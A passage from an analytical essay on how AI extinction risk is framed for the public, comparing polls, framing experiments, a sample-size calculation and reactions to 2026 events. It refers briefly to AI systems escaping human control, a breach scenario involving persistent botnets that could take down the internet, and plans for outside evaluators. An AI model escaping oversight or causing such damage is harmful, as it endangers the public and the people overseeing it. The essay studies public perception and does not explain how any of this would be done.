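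Describing risk in words can also hide disagreement. Harford describes how Tetlock became frustrated with experts who say a country "may soon" face a crisis, which commits them to almost nothing. "AI could kill everyone" is similarly vague, since even LeCun, who puts the chance below 0.01%, could agree with it. Hubinger describes the risk from existing models as "low", which might mean 1% or one in a million.

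This is a good reason for experts to give numbers when asked what they mean, but a weaker reason to open with one on television, where they may not have time to explain what event it covers or how little evidence supports it.

### Polls before and after

Many Americans already feared extinction from AI before September, but few treated it as urgent. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI among their top two issues, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected it.

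Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, and Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about control, a majority wanted AI at the level of human experts either never developed or developed only after someone had confirmed that it could be "controlled and made safe". This result can't show how people respond to "control" by itself, because the wording combines control with safety and the majority combines two different answers.

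The day after Coxon resigned, a poll by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democratic Party, found that 64% of people thought AI would probably threaten humanity's survival. Franzen quotes a journalist who saw a year's worth of change in attitudes in one week.

| Poll | Date | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | nearly 52,000 Americans | they fear job losses from AI | 64% |
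| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Blue Rose, in Franzen | 9 September 2026 | about 2,300 responses | advanced AI is very or somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually | 64% |

The two polls asked different questions, so their results don't show that fear of extinction rose from 27% to 64%. Humanity might overcome a threat to its survival, so more people can agree that such a threat is likely than that extinction is. The pollsters also differed, and a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, had accused Blue Rose of asking leading questions about AI in an earlier survey. To measure the effect of the episode, pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question before and after it.

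### Experiments on wording

Unlike polls, experiments can separate the effect of a phrase from that of everything else in the news. The most relevant study tests the claim that talk of catastrophic risk distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout.

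The Blue Rose figures fit this. 80% of respondents expected extensive job losses and 64% expected a threat to survival, so many must have expected both. This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers, but it doesn't address everything Shendruk and Harford fear. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could push other subjects aside even if no reader became less concerned about them.

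None of these studies compares the two framings directly. The closest is the survey of AI researchers, in which mentioning human inability to control AI doubled the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment. But those respondents were specialists, and they estimated the probability of the same outcome in both questions.

A direct test would show similar groups of people one of three warnings: that AI could kill everyone, that there is a 10% chance of this within ten years, or that people could permanently lose control of AI. Everyone would then answer the same questions about how worried they were, what they thought would happen and which rules they supported. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, when support is around 50%, researchers would need about this many people in each:

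(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Three groups would require about 4,700 people, less than half the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Asking people what they thought would happen is important, because "loss of control" might increase support for regulation simply by making them think of a milder danger.

### How people hear "loss of control"

Without such a test, the reactions in September are the main evidence, and they suggest that talk of losing control also invites comparison with science fiction. Skynet is a fictional AI that people can no longer switch off, so Vance was mocking the fear of losing control more than a probability. Shendruk also linked the two, explaining p(doom) as the chance that AI gets out of our control and kills us, and telling readers to think of Skynet or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Much of the public may picture the same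 story whichever framing they hear.

The opposite danger is that people mistake the threat for a minor malfunction. Amodei expected this, and warned that the Hugging Face breach was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and it did little economic damage. Even sympathetic readers can understate the threat. The software developer Armin Ronacher, who doesn't believe that AI will cause extinction, wrote in *P(doom)* (2026) that he appreciated Amodei describing a scenario that was "not a huge stretch". That scenario was the loss of the entire internet, but Ronacher summarised it as "persistent botnets and other forms of nuisance".

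Ronacher's response still shows how a concrete scenario can help people judge a risk. He found Hubinger's extinction estimate useless, but he could compare Amodei's botnet with past incidents and judge it plausible. Vance made a similar distinction when he dismissed killer robots but accepted the risk of cyberattacks. The familiar mechanism may have persuaded both men, rather than the word "control". A forecaster could assign a probability to the same mechanism.

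People who find a scenario believable may still disagree about what to do. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger. Amodei, by contrast, proposed a plan with three steps. Each AI company would have outside evaluators working inside it, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and then there would be talks with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once. Ronacher shared most of Amodei's concerns but strongly opposed the plan because he thought it would leave a few American companies in charge of the technology. He preferred to make those companies release their models for everyone to use.
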